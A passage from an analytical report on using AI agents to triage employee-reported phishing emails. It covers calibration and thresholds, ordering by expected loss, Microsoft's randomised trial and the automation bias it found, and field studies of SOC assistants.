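| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.232 | 0.218 |

Even the best model's probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average, a large error when the threshold is 0.2. The researchers all give university affiliations and state no connection to TypeSafe AI, which makes Jev. They ran each model once, so the small gap between Jev and Nemotron could easily be chance. Jev also produced its confidence by a different mechanism from the language models, which wrote theirs as text.

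A model calibrated on a test set that is half phishing will overstate the risk in a real queue. The correction uses odds, p ÷ (1 − p). At a base rate of 11.9%, the odds that a report is malicious are 0.135, compared with 1 in the balanced set. A predicted probability of 0.8 has odds of 4. Multiplying these by 0.135 gives corrected odds of 0.54, or a probability of 0.35. This works only if phishing and harmless messages each look the same in the test set and the queue, which is doubtful for reported mail. The team should therefore check the corrected figures against its own past reports.

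Scores can also look more precise than they are. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that each email in a large public collection was phishing. Claude gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. Neither gave a value between 0.3 and 0.7, so thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 would have produced identical decisions. BERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, gave 1,176 different values.

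Standard recalibration could not fix this, because messages with the same score still share a score afterward. Claude's false-alarm rate was 4.0% before and after recalibration, against a target of 1%. Bista and colleagues then tried conformal calibration, which flags an email only if very few of 2,000 known legitimate emails scored as high. This cut Claude's false-alarm rate to 0.8%, but its recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which is too low to use. Averaging three of GPT-4o's answers produced 105 distinct scores and raised recall to 73.2%.

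Conformal calibration controls false alarms only when the comparison emails resemble the ones in the queue. A team sorting reported emails should therefore compare them with past reported emails that proved harmless, rather than with ordinary inbox mail.

### Ordering by expected loss per minute

When more reports exceed the threshold than analysts can open, the team must also decide which to open first. It can rank each report by p × L ÷ t, where p is the probability that the message is malicious, L is the loss that a prompt response would avoid if it is, and t is the minutes of work the report needs. The result is the expected loss avoided per analyst minute.

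An example with two waiting reports shows why we divide by time. Suppose the expected loss from each grows every minute in proportion to p × L. Taking report 1 first makes report 2 wait another t₁ minutes, which adds an expected loss proportional to p₂L₂t₁. Taking report 2 first adds p₁L₁t₂ on the same scale. Report 1 should therefore go first when p₁L₁t₂ is greater than p₂L₂t₁, or equivalently, when p₁L₁ ÷ t₁ is greater than p₂L₂ ÷ t₂. Applying this comparison to every neighbouring pair sorts the whole queue.

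Here are three invented reports. A is a gift-card scam, B is a request to change a supplier's bank details, and C is a link to a sign-in page sent to a system administrator.

| Report | Probability | Avoidable loss | Minutes | Expected loss avoided | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | $1,000 | 3 | $950 | $317 |
| B | 0.40 | $50,000 | 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| C | 0.05 | $20,000 | 2 | $1,000 | $500 |

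The order is A, B, C by probability, but B, C, A by expected loss per minute. An analyst with 12 minutes left in a shift could finish B and C and avoid an expected loss of $21,000. Starting with A would leave too little time for B, and finishing A and C would avoid only $1,950 in expected loss.

Report C ranks above A even though its probability is far below 0.2. Using that threshold for every report ignores differences in severity. It was based on the assumption that a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, and that ratio is clearly too low for a message that could cost $20,000.

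This method's weak point is the loss estimate. B stays ahead of C as long as its avoidable loss is above $12,500, but if the true figure is $5,000, B falls to last place. Few teams could defend an estimate to within a factor of two. Broad bands, such as $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, avoid false precision and may be good enough, because the differences between kinds of fraud are so large. In the FBI's figures for 2025, the average reported loss was about 110 times higher for business email compromise than for phishing and spoofing.

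The estimate should also include only the loss the team can still prevent. If a fraudulent transfer cleared two weeks ago, an analyst who spends ten minutes on it now may recover very little of the money.

### What happens to 1,000 reports

Suppose a queue holds 1,000 reports and 119 are malicious, in line with the base rate Bono measured. Suppose also that a model's precision and recall are both 0.8.

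| | In fact malicious | In fact harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged malicious | 95 | 24 (false alarms) | 119 |
| Judged harmless | 24 (misses) | 857 | 881 |
| Total | 119 | 881 | 1,000 |

If the team closes every report the model classifies as harmless, it closes 881, of which 24 (2.7%) are closed wrongly. A supplier could truthfully advertise that 97.3% of closures are correct, even though the model has missed a fifth of the attacks.

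If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the model's 24 false alarms and 24 misses together cost as much as 120 false alarms. Closing every report would cost as much as 476 false alarms, and treating every report as suspicious would cost as much as 881, so the model is worth having. But once a miss costs more than about 36 times as much as a false alarm, treating every report as suspicious is cheaper than using the model. If a false alarm takes ten minutes at $40 an hour, that threshold is about $240 per miss. A team whose average miss costs more than that should lower the model's threshold for flagging reports, or use the model to order the queue and open as many reports as its staff can handle.

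The counts also depend on the base rate. Microsoft says that more than 90% of reported emails are false positives in most organisations, which implies a base rate below 10%. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), employees of one company reported 7,191 real emails over 15 months. Of these, 3,531 were benign, 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, and the remaining 18% included phishing. The next table keeps the model's recall at 80% and its false-alarm rate among harmless reports at 2.7%.

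| Base rate | Attacks found | False alarms | Misses | Closures | Closures that are wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 26 | 10 | 934 | 1.1% | 61% |
| 10% | 80 | 24 | 20 | 896 | 2.2% | 77% |
| 11.9% | 95 | 24 | 24 | 881 | 2.7% | 80% |
| 18% | 144 | 22 | 36 | 834 | 4.3% | 87% |

When attacks become more common, the model's precision improves, but the reports it closes are also more likely to be real attacks. A manager who watches only precision would think the system was improving during a wave of phishing, while the number of missed attacks rose by half.

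### Grouping reports into campaigns

Forty employees may report the same phishing email within an hour. If the system treats each report separately, analysts may do the same work forty times. Grouping the reports lets an analyst resolve them all with one examination, and it changes their priority. If report A's gift-card scam had reached 40 people, with $1,000 at stake for each, and the group took five minutes to handle, the expected loss avoided per minute would rise from $317 to $7,600, well above report B's figure.

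Grouping also finds copies that nobody reported. In *Phishing in Organizations*, the researchers searched incoming mail for messages similar to the malicious ones employees had reported. They found 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails, an average of about 114 each.

A campaign is a coordinated set of attacks, usually from one source. *Phishing Codebook* (2024) distinguishes it from a cluster, a group of emails that resemble each other whatever their origin. If two criminals buy the same template, their separate campaigns can form one cluster. The team can use clusters to divide up the emails to read, but before blocking a server or looking for other victims, it needs evidence that the messages share a source.

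Links can supply some of that evidence. *EPhishCADE* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first groups phishing pages by layout, since attackers reuse templates. It then connects links that share an IP address, weights each connection by other similarities, and looks for tightly connected groups. Finally, it merges groups whose content is similar. Two links under the same fake PayPal domain, on the same server and with nearly the same page text, would probably end up in one campaign. The method needs no sender names or message text, so organisations can compare campaigns without sharing private mail. However, it cannot group invoice emails that contain only a phone number.

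A wrong verdict on a group does more harm than a wrong verdict on one report, because it applies to every message in the group. The risk is greatest when a group mixes a genuine notice with a close copy of it, so the system should check that the sender and link match before it extends a verdict from one message to another. Forty reports do not prove that a message is malicious, since a clumsy but genuine staff survey can also alarm forty people.

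### What research on alert ranking has measured

Most research on ranking concerns alerts from security software rather than emails reported by people, and the two queues can differ greatly. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. They also found that most studies of prioritisation report ordinary classification scores instead of testing whether the most important alerts came first. Four of the six representative studies they tabulate relied on simulations or benchmark data. The most direct evidence on phishing reports is Bono's trial, in which queue order contributed significantly to the efficiency gain.

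The largest live test among these studies comes from the security company Sophos. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that predicts what an analyst would do with an alert from what analysts did with similar ones. It calculates how often analysts investigated that type of alert, or alerts about the same user or machine, over the past day, week and month, both for each customer and across all customers. Over six months, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week.

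Turcotte and colleagues estimated that error rate by sending analysts a sample of alerts that the system would otherwise have closed. The rate therefore measures disagreement with analysts, who can be wrong too. The approach should suit recurring reports, such as a payroll notice that someone flags every month. It is less useful for a first message from a new domain, because there are few past decisions to learn from.

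A complex model can rank alerts worse than a simple rule. *CT0* (2026) tested a cybersecurity language model on 1.59 million alerts, gathered into 47,064 groups, with enough capacity to review a quarter of the groups. The model's selection contained 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks. Ranking by alert counts alone captured 42.4%, and random selection would have captured about 25%. The model was given only the alert's signature and a rough count, so the test is weak evidence about models with more information. The result is still a reason for buyers to ask how a ranking compares with the simplest rule available.

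Two rankings can also be similarly precise but put almost entirely different alerts at the top. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) tested three models on 74,909 alerts that analysts had already judged. Because many alerts had identical features, the study ranked 503 clusters instead of single alerts and examined each model's top 32. Harmless alerts made up 0%, 0.7% and 4.1% of the three models' selections. Two of the models had no selected clusters in common, and the most similar pair shared about 9% of the clusters that either had selected.

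Ghifiardi and Rachman see this as a reason to combine models, since each finds threats that the others rank lower. A team that uses only one model can miss many attacks, even if its list is full of real ones. The model with no harmless alerts in its top 32 was no better than chance at separating threats from harmless alerts across the whole set. The test did not measure severity, so it can't show which model's list was the most valuable.

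### Inherited bias and unread reports

A model that learns from past decisions also learns the mistakes in them. If tired analysts habitually close reports from warehouse staff, who flag many harmless delivery notices, the model will rank those reports low, analysts will open fewer of them, and the few real attacks among them will become harder to find. In the Sophos deployment, only two missed alerts belonged to incidents that no other alert caught, and both misses resulted from analysts' wrong labels. Turcotte and colleagues propose giving more weight to experienced analysts and to decisions that several people agreed on.

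Bias can also enter indirectly. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's data, the category that the security software gave an alert predicted the analyst's verdict almost perfectly. When the two models that used this category ran without it, harmless alerts made up nearly 90% of the top 32 clusters. If engineers had adjusted the categories to match what analysts tended to escalate, the models would mostly be reproducing the analysts' old habits. The researchers recommend checking whether the categories vary with the analyst, the shift or the age of the rule.

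Ranking can also leave reports at the bottom of the queue unread. If a team can open only 800 of its 1,000 weekly reports, the 200 ranked lowest have to wait, and next week's new reports may push them down again. If those 200 are as risky as the average closure in the example, about five attacks go unread every week. Nobody learns that the model ranked these attacks too low, so the mistakes never reach its training data. Sophos reduces this problem by leaving the system's own closures out of the training data and having analysts examine a sample from every category of alert.

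Ordering the queue by expected loss makes waiting reports wait even longer, because the loss that the team can still prevent shrinks as an attack proceeds, which moves the report further down the queue. A maximum waiting time has to override this ordering, even though some of the reports it brings forward will look like a poor use of an analyst's time.

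## What analysts do differently when a model sorts their queue

A triage model changes analysts' work mainly by reducing the number of reports they review. Bono tested this for Microsoft in 2025, in the first randomised trial of a phishing triage agent. Bono estimated that analysts working with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as analysts working alone, mostly because they could skip the emails it classified as harmless. But when analysts saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict, they missed the attack nearly three times as often as colleagues who saw no verdict.

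### How the Microsoft trial worked

Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and asked each to classify 25 emails as malicious or not. The emails came from the random sample of 93 employee reports described earlier, of which 11 were malicious. For each email, the analysts received a folder with a screenshot of the message, its text and links, pictures of the linked pages, and safe copies of any attachments. They could not go back and change an answer.

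Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

| Group | Analysts | Order of the queue | Agent's verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Blind | 59 | Emails judged malicious come first | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | Emails judged malicious come first | Visible |

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes to test the analysts' vigilance. Each mistake reversed the verdict on an email and attached an explanation written for a similar one. An attack imitating Microsoft 365, for example, got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each queue held five attacks, one of them wrongly labeled "not malicious", and 20 harmless emails, one of them wrongly labeled "malicious". That gave the agent a precision and recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft finds internally on large samples. Bono told the Aware group that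 "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts about 95%.

Pay depended on speed and accuracy. A correct answer earned four points on a malicious email and one point on a harmless one. According to the threshold formula in the previous section, an analyst trying to maximize points should have flagged any email with more than a 20% chance of being malicious. This may partly explain why the control group wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails.

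### Where the productivity gain came from

At the time of Bono's trial, Microsoft's product closed the emails it judged not malicious, and analysts reviewed only the rest. In the trial, the Aware group reviewed all 25 emails so that Bono could measure how analysts handled both kinds. Bono calculated productivity using only the emails that the agent had flagged, as if it had closed the others.

| Share of reports that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | Attacks found per minute, relative to control | Share of the gain from closing "not malicious" emails |
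|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The figure of 6.5 applies to an agent that makes no mistakes. The agent's perfect score on 11 attacks is weak evidence that it makes none, since an agent that catches 80% of attacks would catch all 11 about one time in twelve. Given Microsoft's own larger samples, 5.0 is the better estimate for a queue like the one Bono sampled.

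Bono separated the effects of closing emails and seeing the verdicts by applying the same closing rule to the Blind group's answers. Closing emails accounted for 83% of the gain, and seeing the verdicts and explanations accounted for the other 17%. Moving an email to the back of the queue saves no time if somebody still reads it, although Bono credits the agent's ability to prioritise the queue in the summary. When the Aware group read the whole queue, they took 50.5 minutes on average, compared with 56.9 for the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

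Within that time, the Aware group spent 53% longer on each malicious email than the control group (2.8 minutes against 1.9) and 24% less time on each harmless one (1.8 against 2.4), though the second difference could be due to chance. Bono's table labels these times as seconds, but they must be minutes, because five malicious emails at 2.8 and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 add up to 50, which nearly matches the 50.5 listed for the full queue.

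The published averages give a ratio somewhat higher than 6.5, though the gain is large either way. At a base rate of 11.8%, a control analyst needs about 2.34 minutes per email and finds 79% of the attacks, or 0.040 attacks per minute. With a perfect agent, every email left in the queue is malicious. The Aware group confirmed 88% of those at 2.8 minutes each, or 0.314 attacks per minute, which is 7.9 times the control group's rate. Rounding could lower that ratio only to about 7.5. Bono's formula uses the time spent on attacks the agent had flagged, while the published 2.8 minutes seems to cover all malicious emails. An average of 3.4 minutes on the flagged ones would explain the difference.

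A bigger problem is that the formula leaves out the agent's recall, the share of attacks it flags. If neither raised false alarms, an agent that flagged one attack in ten would score the same as one that flagged them all. Attacks found per minute therefore means little without a figure for the attacks nobody found.

### Fewer false alarms, and perhaps more misses

When the agent closes reports it judges harmless, an attack is found only if the agent flags it and the analyst then agrees. If the agent flags 80% of attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those, the combined recall is 0.8 × 0.88, or 0.70. The control group, which read every report without help, had a recall of 0.79. In a queue of 1,000 reports with 119 attacks, analysts would find 84 attacks with the agent and 94 without it. To match the control group, the agent would need to flag about 90% of attacks.

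Bono adjusted the comparison for the analysts' experience, which reduced the gap from nine percentage points to four. The adjusted difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.497), and Bono concludes that analysts became more productive without reducing protection. The trial was too small to support that conclusion. The estimate and its p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15 points worse to 8 points better. Bono had asked whether recall stayed within a narrow band, such as three points either way. The whole interval would have to fit inside that band to show that it did, but even the central estimate falls outside.

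The adjustment is also puzzling. Analysts with less than a year's experience had recall 8 to 9 points higher than the others, probably because junior staff triage more phishing reports. These less experienced analysts made up 20% of the Aware group and 31% of the control group. That imbalance would account for about one point of the gap, not five, and Bono does not explain the rest.

The control group had time to read every email, which many real teams don't have. A team that can open only 800 of its 1,000 reports, in no particular order, would find about 75 of the 119 attacks at the control group's recall, fewer than the agent's 84. On these figures, the agent increases the number of attacks found for teams that open less than about 89% of their reports and reduces it for teams that open more.

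The improvement in precision is much clearer. Average precision was 0.42 in the control group and 0.88 with the agent, even with the planted mistakes, because analysts cannot raise a false alarm about an email they never see. The F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.77, a 48% increase. Bono's headline gain of 77% again assumes an agent that makes no mistakes, which would make precision 100% whatever the analysts did.

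### Wrong verdicts and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. Bono measured it by comparing how the Aware and control groups handled the same kinds of email:

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' answer | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly judged malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
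| Attack, wrongly judged not malicious | Not malicious | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, correctly judged not malicious | Not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly judged malicious | Malicious | 54% | 48% |

Each analyst had one attack with a false "not malicious" verdict, so the result rests on about 26 misses among 56 Aware analysts and nine among 52 in the control group. The 29-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 46 points, so its size is uncertain, but chance is an unlikely explanation. The same readiness to agree with the verdicts helped on harmless mail, cutting false alarms from 35% to 14%.

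The analysts seem to have treated "malicious" verdicts more critically. The Aware group confirmed 54% of the planted false alarms, and the control group, which worked without the agent, confirmed 48%, so about half the analysts got these emails wrong either way. Bono takes the small difference as a sign that analysts were not rubber-stamping, and the extra time they spent on malicious emails supports this. But each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 points lower to 25 points higher, so the trial could have missed a moderate bias.

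Some of the agreement was reasonable. Bono had told the Aware group that an email with a "not malicious" verdict had only a 5% chance of being an attack, well under the 20% at which the scoring favoured calling an email malicious. An analyst who saw nothing else suspicious would earn the most points by agreeing. But 83% of the control group recognised these attacks from the same folders, so the folders contained evidence that many Aware analysts either did not look for or gave too little weight.

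Other researchers measure automation bias by recording a person's judgement before and after the machine's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance when the person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI estimate. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate can't be compared directly with Bono's 46%, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, whereas Bono's figure covers only wrong verdicts. The pathologists had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which probably made them harder to sway.

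Whether people follow wrong AI advice also depends on who they are. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on easy identification tasks in which the AI's advice was wrong. The West Point group's odds of following the advice were about 60% lower, while beliefs about AI and experience with it made no clear difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field, and the survey suggests that many participants in the other nine had little reason to check the AI's answers.

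Bono's analysts were professionals paid for their performance on a professional task, and they still showed a strong effect. Effort may be one reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. In phishing triage, an analyst can agree with the agent in one click, but disagreeing means searching the folder for evidence and being confident enough in it to overrule the agent.

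### Should analysts see the "not malicious" verdicts?

Bono sees the bias as a reason to let the agent close these emails without review. If analysts mostly agree with a "not malicious" verdict, asking them to review it takes time and adds little protection. But the same result also supports having analysts review the emails without seeing the verdict. Human-factors research favours some version of this. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports in its review of that research that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it.

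The trial's error rates give a rough idea of each policy's downsides. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, an agent with 80% precision and recall classifies 881 emails as harmless, 24 of which are attacks.

| Policy for the 881 emails | Attacks recovered | New false alarms | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close them unread | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review them with the verdict visible | 13 | 120 | 27 |
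| Review them with the verdict hidden | 20 | 300 | 35 |

Analysts who review with the agent's verdict visible would recover more than half of the attacks it missed, which is meaningful protection. The review would also take 27 hours, about two for each attack recovered, and most teams adopt an agent because they lack that time. With the verdict hidden, analysts would find slightly more attacks per hour but raise 300 false alarms that someone would then have to handle.

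The figures for hidden verdicts are probably optimistic. They come from control analysts who read a queue in which one email in five was malicious, and analysts who know that only 24 of 881 emails are malicious may well pay less attention. Bono also made the false verdicts from attacks that the agent had caught. Attacks that an agent misses in practice are likely to look more like ordinary mail, so analysts would miss more of them.

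Hiding the verdict might also achieve less than the comparison suggests. Unlike the control group, the Aware group both saw the verdicts and received the suspicious emails first. The falsely cleared attack always came in the last 20 emails, among 19 harmless ones, where an analyst might have relaxed even without a verdict. The Blind group had the same order but no verdicts, so its results on these emails would show how much the order mattered. Bono reports results on these emails only for the Aware and control groups.

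For a team short of time, the sensible compromise between the two policies is to close most of these emails and have analysts examine a small sample without seeing the model's verdict, as in a blind audit.

### How far the trial applies elsewhere

The trial has other weaknesses. All the attacks came from 11 emails, so one unusually easy or difficult message could affect every result. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and chose the assumptions behind each scenario, though readers can check much of the work using the published formulas and tables. Bono also dropped 13 responses that scored below 40%, four of them from the control group, and reports that this did not substantially change the findings.

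The analysts did not know the company whose mail they were reading. A Microsoft analyst might recognise a regular supplier or an internal newsletter, and would probably raise fewer false alarms than the control group's 35%. The agent's advantage over experienced staff in their own organisation may therefore be smaller. But the prepared folders spared the control group most of the slow work of a real investigation, such as opening links in a sandbox and looking up domains, so an agent that does this work could save more time in practice than in the trial.

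The results also apply only to phishing reports. Microsoft has since renamed the product the Security Alert Triage Agent and started extending it to some identity and cloud alerts.

### AI assistants in live operations

Studies of working SOCs avoid the artificial setting, but it is harder to tell from them what caused an improvement. Most are about AI assistants that summarise incidents and answer questions, while the analyst still works through the queue.

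*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not. It used records of 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024 to measure how resolution times changed in each group after adoption. Relative to the comparison group, adopters were 3% slower in the first month, 13% faster in the second and 30% faster from the third month on. Only the last result was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.049). Its confidence interval runs from almost no improvement to a reduction of about half in resolution time.

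The delay might mean that analysts need time to learn the tool. But an organisation may also hire more analysts in the same budget round in which it buys the tool, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects using their records. They add that organisations willing to pay for the tool probably have the most to gain from it. They also excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve. A short resolution time does not show that the analyst reached the right answer.

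*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, looked at other measures and found that adopters had fewer alerts per incident, which may mean that they stopped attacks earlier. Their closed incidents were also less likely to be reopened, which is the closest either study comes to measuring quality. The researchers again warn that the data cannot establish a cause. Microsoft omits that warning from a sales sheet advertising a 30% cut in resolution time and 23% fewer alerts per incident.

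The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, ran a randomised study with the vendor Dropzone AI in which 148 participants investigated two simulated alerts. Those who used Dropzone's agent finished 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other. According to the association's press release, they were also 22% and 29% more accurate. However, Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy scores of 97% against 86% and 85% against 81%, which are relative gains of only 13% and 5%. The two accounts may use different scoring methods, and a buyer would need to know which method each used before quoting either.

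### Real tickets in a university SOC

Two studies from the University of South Florida examined an agent that gathers evidence about network alerts and drafts the report an analyst would otherwise write. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a paper for a February 2026 workshop, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou timed two researchers on eight real tickets. The researchers had built the agent and worked as entry-level analysts in the SOC. They did each ticket once by hand and once with the agent, alternating which came first.

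| Order | Average time by hand | Average time with the agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 15.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 56% |
| Agent first (4 tickets) | 10.4 minutes | 10.0 minutes | 4% |
| All 8 tickets | 13.1 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 36% |

The reported time saving was about 40%. The order mattered a great deal because analysts solved a ticket faster the second time. A fairer check uses only the first attempt at each ticket, which took 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, a saving of 37%. It is reassuring that the two figures agree, but with four tickets on each side, one difficult case could change the result.

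One ticket shows what supervising an agent involves. After an alert about a possible attack on a web server's database, the agent judged the traffic malicious because of the alert's signature and the sender's poor reputation, and recommended isolating the server. The analyst told it to look at the traffic itself, which was a request for an ordinary image with "Reverse(1)" in the filename. The agent then changed its verdict to a likely false positive. An analyst who followed the original recommendation could have taken a working server offline.

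In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) then let the SOC's analysts use the agent. Between April and July 2026, six experienced analysts worked 108 tickets with it, and the researchers compared the agent's draft for each ticket with the report the analyst filed. The analysts used at least some of the draft's text in 91% of tickets but reached the same verdict as the draft in 67%. In 34 tickets they deleted the recommended action but often kept nearly all of the evidence.

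Most of the disagreements concerned alerts that the agent had labeled uncertain. Analysts closed 26 of these 40 alerts as benign, and 15 of the 26 involved the same signature, which detects a type of network tunnel that students often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew that students did this, but the agent had no tool for finding it out.

The disagreements went in the same direction as in Bono's trial. The analysts lowered eight of the agent's 30 "malicious" verdicts, but the published counts imply that they accepted all 38 "benign" ones. Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the worry that analysts trust AI too much, and the analysts did catch an internet address that the agent had invented. But nobody independently rechecked the 38 benign tickets, so the agreement could reflect good verdicts, automation bias or both.

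The researchers estimate that the three most frequent users saved 30% to 50% of their time. One had a median time of 7.6 minutes per ticket, compared with their own estimate of about 15 minutes by hand. Another had a median of 9.9 minutes, compared with an estimate of 10 to 20. The third had a median of 20.6 minutes, but had estimated 8 minutes by hand for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so the recorded times show no clear saving for that analyst. The recorded times include interruptions, so they overstate the time spent working with the agent. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, and may have picked the ones it handled well.

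### How the job changes

Analysts spend much less time on harmless mail when an agent closes reports. At the control group's pace, analysts take about 39 hours to review 1,000 reports, 881 of which are harmless. An agent with 80% precision and recall would leave them 119 reports, 95 of them malicious. At 2.8 minutes each, those would take under six hours.

The remaining work is harder. The 95 attacks still need a response, which nobody in the trial was assigned to provide, and responding to each can take far longer than classifying it did. The 24 false alarms are also likely to be difficult, because they resembled phishing closely enough to mislead the agent. Average time per report will probably rise even as total hours fall, so a manager who judges analysts by the number of reports they close would penalise them for doing the remaining work.

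Whether the change saves money depends on how much checking remains. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) simulated the costs of using language models in a SOC, including the time analysts spend checking outputs and redoing failed work. Most set-ups lost money. When uncertainty was low, the most accurate models could justify an upfront investment of about 10% of the SOC's baseline operating costs. That rose to 20% if redoing failed work took no time, and to 80% to 90% if the model worked with full autonomy. These results come from a simulation with assumed inputs and cover security alerts in general. But they fit Bono's finding that most of the gain comes from work analysts no longer do, though nobody is then checking that work for mistakes.

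An analyst can check a screenshot of a reputation service in seconds, but has to repeat the lookup to verify an agent's written claim that the service found nothing. In the university SOC, analysts used the agent on only three tickets in the first four weeks, and one insisted on repeating its lookups by hand. The researchers then had the agent attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, as analysts did in their own reports. Use rose sharply, and analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the later tickets. However, other things changed in the same months, and the researchers did not run a controlled comparison.

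Supervision also includes writing instructions for the agent. The university analysts wrote standing instructions that set the order of the checks and the layout of the report, and used them in 55 of the 108 tickets. They left the typical draft in those tickets almost unchanged. Such instructions make the agent more useful, but they can also change its error rates, as the tests of system prompts showed, and a convenient report layout is not evidence that the verdicts are still sound.

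Somebody also has to maintain the information the agent relies on. In the Russian trade-press article *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, Antipov (2026) points out that an agent can build a convincing but false account from servers whose clocks disagree, or treat a missing log as a sign that nothing happened. For phishing, the equivalent is an outdated supplier list or a mailbox the agent cannot search. Analysts who used to work around such gaps from memory now have to find and fix them.

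Analysts will probably need to keep providing this supervision for some time. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In the survey, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. Their complaints included false positives, trouble with new kinds of threat, and confident wrong answers.

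Some analysts prefer the new job. One in the university SOC said the agent "takes time away from the boring procedural tasks so I can analyze better", and later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the agent's name). Some evidence suggests that people can learn from such tools. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people classified phishing emails with a language model's help. They raised fewer false alarms, and some of the improvement lasted when they went back to working alone. But those participants saw the harmless emails as well as the malicious ones. A junior analyst whose agent closes nearly all the harmless mail has far fewer chances to learn what a genuine payroll notice looks like, and will need that knowledge to recognise the agent's mistakes.

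## Closing reports without a human look

When a triage agent flags a harmless email, an analyst opens it and corrects the mistake in perhaps ten minutes. But nobody has a reason to open a closed report, so when the agent wrongly closes a report of a real attack, the inquiry usually ends. If the system also tells the employee that the email was harmless, she may go back and click the link. Closure is also the agent's most common decision. In the earlier example, it closed 881 of 1,000 reports, including 24 attacks. Teams accept the risk because, as Bono found in a trial, most of the time saved comes from reports that analysts no longer read.

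### How Microsoft's agent closes a report

Microsoft's agent starts when an employee reports an email and Defender creates an alert. According to documentation from May 2026, the agent assigns the alert to itself and tags the incident, so analysts can filter the queue for its work. It then examines the message, links and attachments, and searches the organisation's other security data for related activity.

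If the agent judges the email harmless, it labels the alert a false positive and resolves it. If it judges the email malicious, it labels the alert a true positive and leaves the incident open for an analyst. In both cases it records its reasons in the incident, and Microsoft's audit service logs its actions. An analyst can therefore reconstruct any closure, but would need a reason to review it. Microsoft lists three metrics for the agent's performance page: daily activity, average triage time and computing capacity used. None of these is an error rate, so they don't show whether the agent closed reports correctly.

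The agent needs five permissions. Four let it use Microsoft's AI service and read security data, email metadata and email content, and the fifth lets it manage alerts. None of them lets it delete mail or disable an account, so the worst it can do is close an alert it should have left open. Microsoft recommends giving the agent its own identity, and tells organisations to give the staff who monitor it at least the same permissions. Without those permissions, a supervisor might be unable to see the email behind a verdict.

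Correcting a verdict affects later ones only if the analyst chooses to teach the agent, checks the "lesson" it draws from the explanation, and saves it. A lesson can be too broad. If an analyst teaches the agent that invoices from a supplier's domain are legitimate, the lesson will also count in favour of a fraudulent invoice from that supplier's hijacked account. Only a security administrator can reject a saved lesson, so an administrator should regularly review the ones that make closure more likely.

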